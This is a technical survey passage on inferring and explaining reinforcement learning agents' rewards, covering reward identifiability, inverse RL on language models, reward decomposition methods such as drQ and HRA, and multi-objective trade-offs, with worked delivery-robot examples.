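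Over a whole run, the additions nearly all cancel. The first step from $s_0$ to $s_1$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The next step counts for $\gamma$ times as much, so it adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, which removes the $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ term. If the potential is 0 where the run ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. In an endless task, discounting shrinks the leftover term at the far end to nothing. Every run that starts in $s$ therefore loses the same amount, whichever action comes first:

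$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The gaps between actions don't change, so neither a greedy agent nor a Boltzmann agent behaves any differently.

The step rewards, however, can change greatly. In one example, turning left at the junction gives a reward of −1, turning right gives −1.5, and either corridor leads in one more step to the recipient's door and a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-values are 8.0 for left and 7.5 for right. A potential function could then assign 3 to the junction, 10 to the right corridor, and 0 to everything else.

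| | Left: turn, then door | Right: turn, then door | Q-values of left and right, γ = 0.9 | Q-values of left and right, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −1, then 10 | −1.5, then 10 | 8.0 and 7.5 | 4.0 and 3.5 |
| Shaped reward | −4, then 10 | 4.5, then 0 | 5.0 and 4.5 | 1.0 and 4.5 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the gap is 0.5 in both rows. Someone who read the step rewards as the robot's likes and dislikes would conclude from the original reward that it slightly dislikes both turns, and from the shaped reward that it likes turning right and hates turning left. They couldn't tell which is correct from any record of its turns.

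Ng and colleagues also proved that shaping and multiplication by a positive constant are the only changes to the reward that are guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further knowledge of the environment. Wiewiora (2011) compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Q-values set by the potential. The two make the same updates throughout learning, so under a broad class of choice rules an observer can't tell them apart even by watching them learn.

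### What each kind of data reveals

An observer learns more about the reward from an agent that sometimes errs than from one that never does, provided that the errors follow the Boltzmann rule. If the robot always takes the best action, a hundred left turns show only that left has the higher Q-value. If it follows the Boltzmann rule, the frequency of its mistakes reveals the gap between the Q-values divided by the temperature. For example, a robot that turns left on 62 visits out of 100 has a gap of about half the temperature.

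Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what an observer could learn about the reward from an unlimited supply of each of several kinds of data. The table gives some of their results for a single known environment.

| Data | What it determines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Which actions are best in each state | The size of every gap, and most of the step rewards |
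| Boltzmann choice frequencies, known temperature | The gaps between actions in each state | Shaping, and how reward is divided among possible next states |
| Q-values | The average reward for each action in each state | How reward is divided among possible next states |
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | The reward for every step that can occur | Rewards for impossible steps |
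| Noiseless comparisons of the same stretches | Which stretches have the higher return | The scale, and in some environments more |

In the last two rows, a person looks at two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. Noisy comparisons again reveal more than perfect ones, because how often the person picks A over B (62% of the time, for example) shows how much better A is. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

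The ambiguity is often harmless, because all the rewards that fit a Boltzmann policy have the same best policy in that environment. An engineer who only wants the robot to perform well there can use any of them. The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose a lift takes the robot to the third or fourth floor with equal probability. A reward of 10 for the third floor and −10 for the fourth has the same average as a reward of 0 for both, so the robot's behaviour can't show which one it has. If a technician repairs the lift so that it always goes to the third floor, the ride is worth 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards can depend on the next state, a reward inferred this way is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one.

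Although changed environments cause problems when using an inferred reward, they can help to infer it in the first place. In the last column of the junction table, where the discount factor is 0.5, the original reward still favours left while the shaped one favours right, so observing a second robot with the same reward and this shorter horizon would show which is correct. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that two suitably different environments or discount factors are typically enough to identify the reward of agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three agents and notes that one degree of freedom always remains.

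In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) argue that ambiguity about the reward is superficial when it concerns only how the reward is written down. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental, and give an algorithm that removes it by choosing which environments to put the agent in. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states. But the algorithm assumes that the observer can place the agent in any environment, which is realistic for a simulated robot and much less so for a person.

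### A wrong model of the agent

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how wrong the observer can be and still infer a reward with the right best policy, or one that ranks all policies correctly. If the observer assumes the agent is optimal, the inference can fail with any mistake in that assumption. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule can be wrong about the temperature and still get the whole ranking right. That observer can also get the best policy right when the agent follows some other rule, as long as the agent tries every action and takes the best ones most often. But under any of the standard models, the inference can fail if the observer has the wrong discount factor or a wrong description of the environment.

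At the junction, assuming the wrong discount factor can mislead the observer. Suppose the robot has the original reward and a discount factor of 0.5, which makes left better by 0.5, while the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.9, the shaped reward also makes left better by 0.5, so it fits the choices perfectly and the observer may settle on it. But at the robot's real discount factor, that reward makes right better by 3.5. Even if the real factor is 0.89, a potential of 100 in the right corridor is enough to reverse the preference.

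Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that it ranks all policies as the true reward does. They prove that even a very small mistake about the discount factor or the environment makes it impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5, and at 0.5 the two rewards are almost unrelated. Tiny errors in the observed choice frequencies can be even worse. At a temperature of 1, an agent turns left 50.025% of the time if the Q-value gap is 0.001 and 49.975% of the time if it is −0.001, so an observer could easily mistake one for the other, although the preferences are opposite.

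These are worst cases, and an observer who sees a near-even split would probably conclude that the robot is close to indifferent. Skalse and Abate also accept that some of the problems disappear if the observer can rule out most rewards in advance. For example, if the reward comes from a single known kind of step, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them.

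For people, though, even the form of discounting is in doubt. Psychologists find that hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $t$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kt)$, fits people's choices better than exponential discounting does. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home has a reward of 0. With $k = 1$, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

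An observer who assumes exponential discounting and no mistakes would have to conclude that this person likes buying gym memberships. Knowing the correct discounting rule would prevent that error. But Skalse and Abate prove that even then, the behaviour of agents who discount non-exponentially generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy for them.

### Three readings of one policy

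Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an agent's reward and its way of making decisions cannot be inferred together from behaviour without assumptions about the agent. They describe an agent as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward and $p$ is a planner. A planner can be any rule that takes a reward and returns a policy, and it includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

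The robot that turns left when the lights are on has at least three such descriptions. Let $R$ be the reward function that gives 1 when the robot follows its rule and 0 when it breaks it.

- The robot maximises $R$, taking the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The robot minimises $-R$. Following the rule now has a reward of −1, and the robot picks the lowest reward it can get.
- The robot has a reward of 0 for everything, and its planner returns the same policy whatever the reward.

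These descriptions predict the same turns in every lighting condition but give the robot completely different goals. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planning also works on more sensible descriptions. An agent that wants to deliver parcels and plans well makes the same choices as one that wants to avoid delivering them but always chooses the worst action for that goal.

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding one instruction, to apply $p$ to $R$, turns a program for any pair $(p, R)$ into a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code also turn the policy into any of the three descriptions above, so all three are about as simple as a description can be. Reversing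 the signs of both $p$ and $R$ takes only a line or so, so simplicity can't separate a sensible description from its opposite.

A sensible description of a person is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it occurs. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would have to include such details and separate them from what the person really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, and that centuries of work have produced no simple method for deciding. The rest of the argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language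 in which the sensible description is a single character.

Observing an agent in varied environments resolves much of the ambiguity about its reward if the agent is known to be optimal, but it can't distinguish an agent that maximises $R$ from one that minimises $-R$, because the two act the same in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about one another's motives.

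Such an assumption can be modest. Assuming that the robot does better than chance at achieving its goal is enough to rule out the reversed reading. For a machine, the program can also serve as evidence. An engineer who finds a table of Q-values and an instruction to pick the largest has good grounds for calling the robot a maximiser, while one who finds two if-statements about the lights has equally good grounds for saying that it has no reward.

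### Recovering rewards from trained systems

Experiments on trained systems have an advantage over studies of people, because researchers can choose the reward, train an agent on it and then check what the inference method recovers. Language models fit the reinforcement learning framework well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the state as the text so far and an action as adding the next word or word fragment, with only the reward missing.

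In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a reward that was higher for less toxic text. They then tried to recover this reward from examples of text. Their method adds a single layer to a language model to score each text, and adjusts the layer until non-toxic examples score higher than toxic ones by a set margin. It uses only running text, whereas other researchers fit utility scales to the choices that language models state when asked.

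On 500 held-out sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered rewards classified 84.15% correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. Both figures are slightly higher than the original reward's score, which is good for a toxicity detector but also shows that the recovered reward isn't the same function as the original. In a preliminary experiment with sentences that each ended in a kind or an insulting adjective, the rank correlation between the recovered and original rewards was 0.40, where 1 would mean an identical order.

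A more demanding test is to train a new model on the recovered reward. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts was 12.38% before this kind of training, 6.71% after training on the original reward and 6.15% after training on the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.65%, 22.16% and 22.29%. Training on the original reward barely changed the larger model's toxicity, so the close match there is weak evidence that the recovered reward has the same effect as the original.

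The method's task was also much easier because Joselowitz and colleagues knew that the reward was about toxicity and provided toxic and non-toxic sentences for it to separate. A classifier trained on such sentences would learn to detect toxicity even if no model had been rewarded for avoiding it. Joselowitz and colleagues advise choosing prompts that capture "the property of interest", but someone auditing an unfamiliar model would first have to guess that property.

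The ambiguity also appeared in practice. Joselowitz and colleagues' procedure produced 60 versions of the reward for the smaller model, one after each pass of training. Eight of these classified text about equally well but assigned quite different scores. Some gave toxic text large penalties, and others mostly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this a strength, since the versions could reflect different human preferences and a developer can choose among them. That makes sense if the goal is a useful reward, but the disagreement is a problem for anyone trying to identify the particular reward the model was trained on.

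Another difficulty is that a recovered reward is usually a neural network, which nobody can read. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple, recovers it as a short Python program instead. A language model writes several candidate reward functions from examples of expert and random behaviour. The system scores each candidate by how well it gives high values to the expert's states and low values to the others. It then shows the language model the code of the better candidates along with states they got wrong, asks for improved versions, keeps the best and repeats. In some experiments it also trains an agent on the best candidate and adds that agent's behaviour to the examples that should score low.

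BabyAI is a set of maze tasks with instructions such as opening two doors in order. Eight expert runs per task were enough for Sapora and colleagues to find rewards that perfectly separated expert from non-expert states on held-out data. They then trained new agents on these rewards and compared them with agents trained on the true reward and with GAIL, an older imitation method that received 2,000 expert runs per task. The table shows success rates on some of the levels.

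| BabyAI level | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Place between (new level) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Open the matching door (new level) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Sapora and colleagues designed the new levels so that they couldn't have been in the language model's training data. On one, hardly any agent succeeded even with the true reward. On the other, agents trained on the recovered reward did less than half as well as those trained on the true one, although the recovered reward had separated the example states perfectly. Some of the success on the older levels may therefore come from information about BabyAI in the language model's training data. The method also works less well when a state consists of many numbers. On a simulated humanoid body, agents trained on its rewards earned average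 returns of about 5,800 to 5,900, compared with 6,455 for the true reward and 6,521 for GAIL with 200 expert runs.

Readable code lets people check what a reward function rewards, which is an advantage over a neural network, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. When agents learned too slowly from a recovered reward, Sapora and colleagues had the language model rewrite it so that it rose steadily along the expert's path. On the two-door level, this greatly improved both learning speed and the final result. A person reading the rewritten code would find rewards for partial progress and might mistake them for the expert's own goals, although the language model had added them to help a different agent learn.

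In BabyAI, the expert was a program that solves the levels algorithmically. Because a level ends when the agent succeeds, only the last state of each expert run counted as a good example. The recovered reward code therefore mainly tests whether the task is complete. It accurately describes what the expert achieved, but the expert did not use such a reward to choose its moves.

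## Experiments that split an agent's expected reward into named parts

Engineers who build an agent know its reward because they wrote it. The reward is often a sum of several items, and in ordinary training the agent learns only from the total. OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2, for example, learned from the sum of more than ten items, including kills, deaths and net worth. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) propose keeping such items apart and having the agent learn a Q-value for each. An engineer can then see which items favour an action and which count against it.

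The designer first names the reward types, and the environment returns one number per type at every step. The Q-value for type $c$, written $Q_c$, counts only rewards of that type. Since the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, the parts add up to the ordinary Q-value:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{c} Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

The agent still takes the action with the highest total expected reward, so reward decomposition doesn't change its goal. It only preserves information that would be lost by adding the parts together. Miura's lists of rewards, by contrast, can express tasks that no single reward can.

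### Comparing two actions

With this method, the delivery robot's Q-values at the junction might break down as follows.

| | Delivery | Battery | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | −1 | −1 | 8.0 |
| Right | 8 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 7.5 |
| Difference | +2 | −0.7 | −0.8 | +0.5 |

The bottom row is what Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation. For each reward type, it subtracts the Q-value of the alternative $a_2$ from that of the chosen action $a_1$:

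$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Turning left has a higher expected reward only for deliveries, and it has larger expected penalties for collisions and battery use. This counts against the explanations that the left corridor is emptier or that it runs past a charging point, both of which were compatible with the totals alone.

A long list of differences is hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation. Its positive half, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. If $d$ is the sum of the disadvantages and $|M|$ is the number of reward types in a set $M$, then

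$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|,\qquad \text{MSX}^{+}=\arg\min_{M}|M|\ \text{ such that }\ \sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

For the robot, $d$ is 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5. The delivery advantage of 2 is larger, so delivery alone is a sufficient reason to turn left.

The negative half, MSX⁻, shows why the positive half can't be any smaller. Remove the smallest advantage from MSX⁺, call the remaining sum $v$, and find the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds it:

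$$v=\sum_{c\in \text{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in \text{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c,\qquad \text{MSX}^{-}=\arg\min_{M}|M|\ \text{ such that }\ \sum_{c\in M}-\Delta_c>v$$

Delivery is the only member of the robot's positive set, so $v$ is 0 and either disadvantage is enough on its own. Juozapaitis and colleagues break such ties in favour of the larger one, which makes collision the critical disadvantage. The resulting explanation is that the robot turned left for the delivery, despite a higher expected penalty from collisions. This explanation omits the battery, which matters almost as much as the collisions.

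### Three rules for learning the parts

The parts are only useful if they are accurate, and that depends on how the agent learns them. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three rules that all update each part in the same way as Q-learning:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\left(r_c+\gamma\, Q_c(s',a')-Q_c(s,a)\right)$$

The three update rules differ only in $a'$, the action the update assumes the agent will take next. Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) uses the action with the highest total across all parts. The hybrid reward architecture (HRA) uses, for each part, the action that is best for that part alone. The drSARSA rule uses the action the agent actually takes next, which may be a random exploratory one.

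Suppose a step brings the robot to another junction, where it can cross the lobby or go round the back. Crossing the lobby is worth 12 for delivery, −1 for battery and −4 for collisions, a total of 7. Going round the back is worth 10, −2 and 0, a total of 8. The table shows the values of $Q_c(s',a')$ under each rule. For drSARSA, the values are averaged over many visits.

| Rule | Next action assumed | Delivery | Battery | Collision | Total |
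|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drQ | Back | 10 | −2 | 0 | 8 |
| HRA | Lobby for delivery and battery, back for collision | 12 | −1 | 0 | 11 |
| drSARSA, ε = 0.1 | Back 95% of the time, lobby 5% | 10.1 | −1.95 | −0.2 | 7.95 |

The robot can't get HRA's total return of 11, because it can't take both routes at once. The drSARSA values are correct for a robot that keeps exploring, but engineers usually switch exploration off once training ends. The finished robot never crosses the lobby, so it never incurs the −0.2 for collisions. Reducing exploration during training doesn't solve this, because comparing two actions also requires accurate values for the one the robot rarely takes.

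Only drQ's values describe the robot that always takes the action with the highest total. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each part converges to its correct value under the best policy if the agent stores its values in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace. The usual proof for Q-learning relies on updates that always reduce the error by a fixed factor. That argument doesn't work for the parts early in training, when the action with the highest total may still be changing, but Juozapaitis and colleagues show that it works after a finite number of updates. The proof doesn't cover the neural-network version that they use in their experiments.

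HRA's error can also stop an agent from collecting any reward. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that can stay where it is or collect one of two rewards, each worth 1. Collecting either reward ends the run. Under HRA's rule, staying put is worth $\gamma(1+1)$, because each part assumes that the agent will collect that part's own reward at the next step. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.5, this value is greater than 1, so the agent waits forever.

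Laroche and colleagues observed the same problem in Pac-Boy, a maze game with fruit and ghosts. With a discount factor of 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With 0.4, it played almost perfectly but became unreliable when they added a little noise to the rewards. A player with an update rule like drQ's did well at 0.9, even with the noise.

HRA's attraction is that it learns quickly, because each learner can ignore most of the game. Pac-Boy has about $10^{28}$ states, but the learner for one piece of fruit needs only the player's position and whether the fruit is still there. With such limited inputs, drQ's rule also loses its guarantee, because no single learner can compute which action has the highest total.

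### Walking into a wall in Cliffworld

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the three rules in Cliffworld, a grid small enough for them to calculate the true value of every part. Its reward types are cliffs, gold, monsters and treasure. A run ends when the agent reaches a cliff, a monster or a treasure, and the best route goes around a line of cliffs to a treasure worth 15.

Over five training runs, the neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA both learned this route, and their estimates of the parts were very close to the true values. HRA failed to learn the route, and its estimates were far off. The experiment therefore shows that HRA gives misleading explanations, but the argument for preferring drQ to drSARSA is mainly theoretical.

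In the cell directly below the treasure, HRA's agent kept trying to move right, into a wall, until the run ended. One step up would have brought it the treasure. HRA's values for treasure were similar to those of the other methods, but the agent stayed put because HRA also predicted a reward for gold after every action except going up. Going up ends the run, while the gold values are calculated as if the agent will fetch the gold after any other move.

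The discount factor here is 0.99, so a wasted step lowers the value of the treasure only from 15 to 14.85. If the agent expects a gold reward of more than 0.15 from moving into the wall, it prefers that move. Because it then remains in the same cell, it makes the same choice again.

The gold value is a false prediction, since the agent never fetches any gold. It still causes the agent's behaviour, because the agent acts on the total and would move up if someone deleted the gold part. An engineer looking for the fault needs this value, but it would mislead a passenger who wants to know what a vehicle will do next.

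### Shaping rewards in Lunar Lander

In Lunar Lander, a standard test environment, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently. The agent gets 100 for a safe landing and loses 100 for a crash. The reward also includes parts for fuel used by the main and side engines, and shaping rewards for the craft's angle, speed, distance from the pad and whether its legs touch the ground.

Agents trained with drQ and drSARSA landed reliably. When an agent fired the engine near the ground, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, although Juozapaitis and colleagues had expected the main reason to be avoiding a crash. They found the same pattern at most other decision points and concluded that the shaping rewards almost entirely govern the policy.

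There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. First, comparing Q-values shows the effect of only one action. A skilled lander can probably recover from one missed engine burst, so the crash part may hardly differ between firing and not firing, even if the crash penalty was essential for learning to land. Second, shaping rewards of the kind that Ng, Harada and Russell proved harmless would change every action's Q-value by the same amount, so the shaping part would not differ between actions. If the learned values are accurate, the shaping in Lunar Lander must therefore be a kind that can change which action is best.

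HRA's agent often crashed. Shortly before one crash, it preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine, and the parts show that this avoided expected penalties for fuel, speed and instability. The parts also revealed a fault in training that a single total would have hidden. HRA had learned large positive values for reward types that can only be negative, such as the penalty for speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. Early in training, it had pushed some values slightly above zero, and later updates amplified the error.

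### Agents with a separate policy network

The agents described so far choose actions by comparing their total expected rewards, so changing one part can change the choice. In agents trained with methods like PPO, learned values only guide the training of a separate policy, so the parts can explain only why training made an action more likely.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to soft actor-critic, an agent of this type. A straightforward version performed clearly worse than the original agent, because learning many values at once is harder than learning one. After two changes to the training procedure, it performed about as well as the original across eight simulated control tasks.

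They also introduce a measure of how much each part affects a decision. When actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, training nudges the policy in the direction that raises the total fastest. The *influence* of part $i$ is how much this nudge would change without it:

$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a)-\nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a)\big\rVert$$

Here $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without part $i$, and $\lambda$ is the size of the nudge. A part with a large value can still have almost no influence if that value is nearly the same for every action. In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training, much as Juozapaitis and colleagues had found with other algorithms.

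The best evidence that these parts identify causes of behavior comes from a two-legged robot that had to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot often just stood still. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration, so they cut its weight to a hundredth of normal and then gradually restored it. Over ten trials, the robots made more early progress and learned faster, as expected if the penalty had been discouraging exploration.

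The named parts of an agent's expected reward describe only the policy it has learned. Changing a part's weight in the sum doesn't show what the agent would do after retraining with that weight, which is a problem when people want to adjust the agent's priorities.

### Splitting expected reward by time

The robot's delivery values, 10 for left and 8 for right, could mean that parcels arrive sooner by the left corridor or that more of them arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) separates rewards by when the agent expects them instead of by type. The network predicts the reward for each of the next $N$ steps, plus one number for all later rewards, and the agent acts on the sum.

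In the simplest example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Split by time, they become [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26] and [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81]. Both routes bring 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because most of them come sooner.

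Towers and colleagues then retrained existing agents for three Atari games to make such predictions. The retrained agents scored about as well as the originals or slightly better (399 against 387 in Breakout, for example), and training ran about 10% slower. In Space Invaders, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits the rate at which the player can shoot. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent's predictions for firing and waiting differed only in one reward, which it expected slightly later if it waited. The two actions could therefore have nearly equal Q-values just because an agent that waits will fire a moment later.

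The expected rewards are easy to interpret because Atari agents usually train on rewards limited to between −1 and 1. If every reward is 0 or 1, the expected reward at a step equals the probability of getting a 1. If rewards come in several sizes, an expected reward of 0.5 could mean a 50% chance of 1 or a 10% chance of 5.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, present a method that predicts the probability of each named event at each future step. They tested it on a simulated taxi that uses one unit of fuel per move and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi heads straight for the passenger and will most likely complete the trip after nine or ten steps. With 9 units, it refuels first and picks up the passenger at about step 18. The predictions also show a small risk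 of running out of fuel when the taxi starts with 10 units, which a designer could reduce by raising the penalty for it.

Because the taxi's world is small, Ruggeri and colleagues could compare the predictions with exact calculations. The errors were tiny on average, with every mean squared error below 0.0006. But the largest errors in a probability were between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the taxi chose and as high as 0.78 for actions it didn't, so a comparison with an unchosen action can occasionally be badly wrong.

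Ruggeri and colleagues train these predictors after the policy is finished. The predictors usually forecast the consequences of the taxi's action correctly but play no role in choosing that action, which is the opposite of HRA's parts in Cliffworld.

### Linking the parts to what the agent sees

A part of the expected reward can show that the agent expects to be rewarded for filling a hole without showing what in the image led it to expect this. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give an example from Gopher, a game in which a farmer earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. When they used a standard technique to highlight the areas of the screen that most affected the Q-value for filling holes, it highlighted the scoreboard, which changes only after the farmer has earned the reward.

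The paper's own method, R-Mask, learns a separate mask for each part of the reward. A mask hides some of what the agent observes, and what remains must still be enough to predict that part. Further penalties keep the masks small and reduce the overlap between them. Fidelity is the share of decisions that stayed the same when the agent had only the unmasked information. The table compares R-Mask with a version without the size and overlap penalties.

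| Game and version | Fidelity | Approximate share of information kept | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, R-Mask | 84.6% | 11% | 14.5 |
| Gopher, without penalties | 79.9% | 49% | 12.5 |
| MsPacman, R-Mask | 65.8% | 44% | 27.9 |
| MsPacman, without penalties | 88.2% | 93% | 29.7 |

In Gopher, about a tenth of the information is enough to reproduce most of the decisions. In MsPacman, a third of the decisions change, so the masks leave out information that the agent's choices depend on. One likely reason is that the rewards in MsPacman depend on one another. Eating an energy pill earns only 1, but it lets the player eat ghosts worth 5 each. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that interdependent rewards are difficult for their method.

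A variant called Q-Mask makes the agent choose its actions from the masked information, which ties the masks more closely to its decisions. In a small maze where Lu and colleagues knew which objects mattered, Q-Mask's masks were more accurate than R-Mask's. In the Atari games, however, its masks included more irrelevant objects, and the agent's score in MsPacman fell to 19.8.

### Who chooses the parts

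Researchers still regularly use reward decomposition. Saulières counts ten works that explain actions by expected reward, many of them through decomposition. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) presents drQ as a way to explain agents that manage radio networks. Decomposition requires someone to choose the parts, and the same agent's expected reward can be split correctly in many ways.

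In the robot's case, a designer might divide the delivery reward into one part for handing over the parcel and another for being on time, each with an advantage of 1 for turning left. The totals are still 8.0 and 7.5, so the robot still turns left. But the minimal sufficient explanation grows from two reasons, delivery and collision, to all four. It now needs both advantages, because neither alone outweighs the 1.5 of disadvantages. It also needs both battery and collision, because neither alone exceeds the advantage of 1 that remains when one of the delivery parts is removed. A designer could also combine battery and collision under the name "running costs", and a visitor would then never learn that the left corridor is more dangerous.

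The names given to parts of a reward can mislead even when the split is sensible. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm to pick up cubes, but not bowls, in a fixed order of colours. With the reward split into colour and shape, the robot chose correctly 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.6% for ordinary Q-learning. In one scene, it preferred a blue cube, with values of 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, to a red cube with values of 0.017 and 0.745. ChatGPT's fluent explanation of these values was that the blue cube's better colour made up for its lower shape value, although both objects were cubes.

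But both objects are cubes, and the shape reward is the same for every cube. The gap in the "shape" value must therefore come from something else, such as the chance of a successful grip, the objects left for later or an error in learning. The bar chart and the sentence both label the gap "shape", so people would naturally conclude that the red object was more cube-like. User studies can test whether explanations like this improve people's understanding.

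Language models can now also choose the parts. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses one to identify the components of a reward function from its code and rewrite the code to return them separately. The system then splits the agent's Q-values by component and by time. This saves work, but the names are now a language model's interpretation of the code. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) divides the value of a player's action into three parts, for shots, the end of possession and time with the ball in the attacking third. The researchers set the weights of these parts by judgement. Doubling the weight for shots would double that part's contribution to the value of every action, without any change in the matches.

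Even a well-chosen split shows only what the agent expects, not which experiences led to those expectations. *D'BEAST* (2026) looks for those experiences in a simulated self-driving car. The method replays the car's training exactly, once in full and once without a particular bad experience from the log, and compares the gap between two actions' Q-values across the two runs. If the car's preference for braking at a crossing shrinks when the replay omits one recorded collision, that collision is part of why the car brakes there.

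## Agents trained on several objectives and explanations of their trade-offs

Decomposed Q-values can't show what the delivery robot would do if collisions mattered more. At the junction, turning left was worth 10 for delivery, −1 for battery and −1 for collisions, and turning right was worth 8, −0.3 and −0.2. Doubling the collision penalty would make the totals 7 for left and 7.3 for right, which suggests that the robot would turn right. But these values assume that the robot keeps driving as it does now. A robot trained with the doubled penalty might learn to slow down in the left corridor, which could change the values for left to 9.5, −1 and −0.6, with the doubling included. Left would then total 7.9, and the robot would still turn left.

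Multi-objective reinforcement learning prepares an agent for more than one set of priorities. The environment returns a vector reward with one number per objective, much as in reward decomposition, but the designer keeps the objectives separate from the rule that combines them and can change that rule.

### One policy or a whole front

Without a scalarisation rule there is usually no single best policy. Suppose the delivery robot could learn any of four driving styles.

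| Policy | Parcels per day | Bumps into people per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40 | 2.0 |
| Balanced | 36 | 0.8 |
| Careful | 30 | 0.2 |
| Hesitant | 34 | 1.0 |

The balanced policy does better than the hesitant one on both parcels and bumps, so anyone who wants more parcels and fewer bumps has no reason to choose the hesitant policy. The other three policies form the Pareto front, and choosing among them requires deciding how many extra parcels would justify one more bump.

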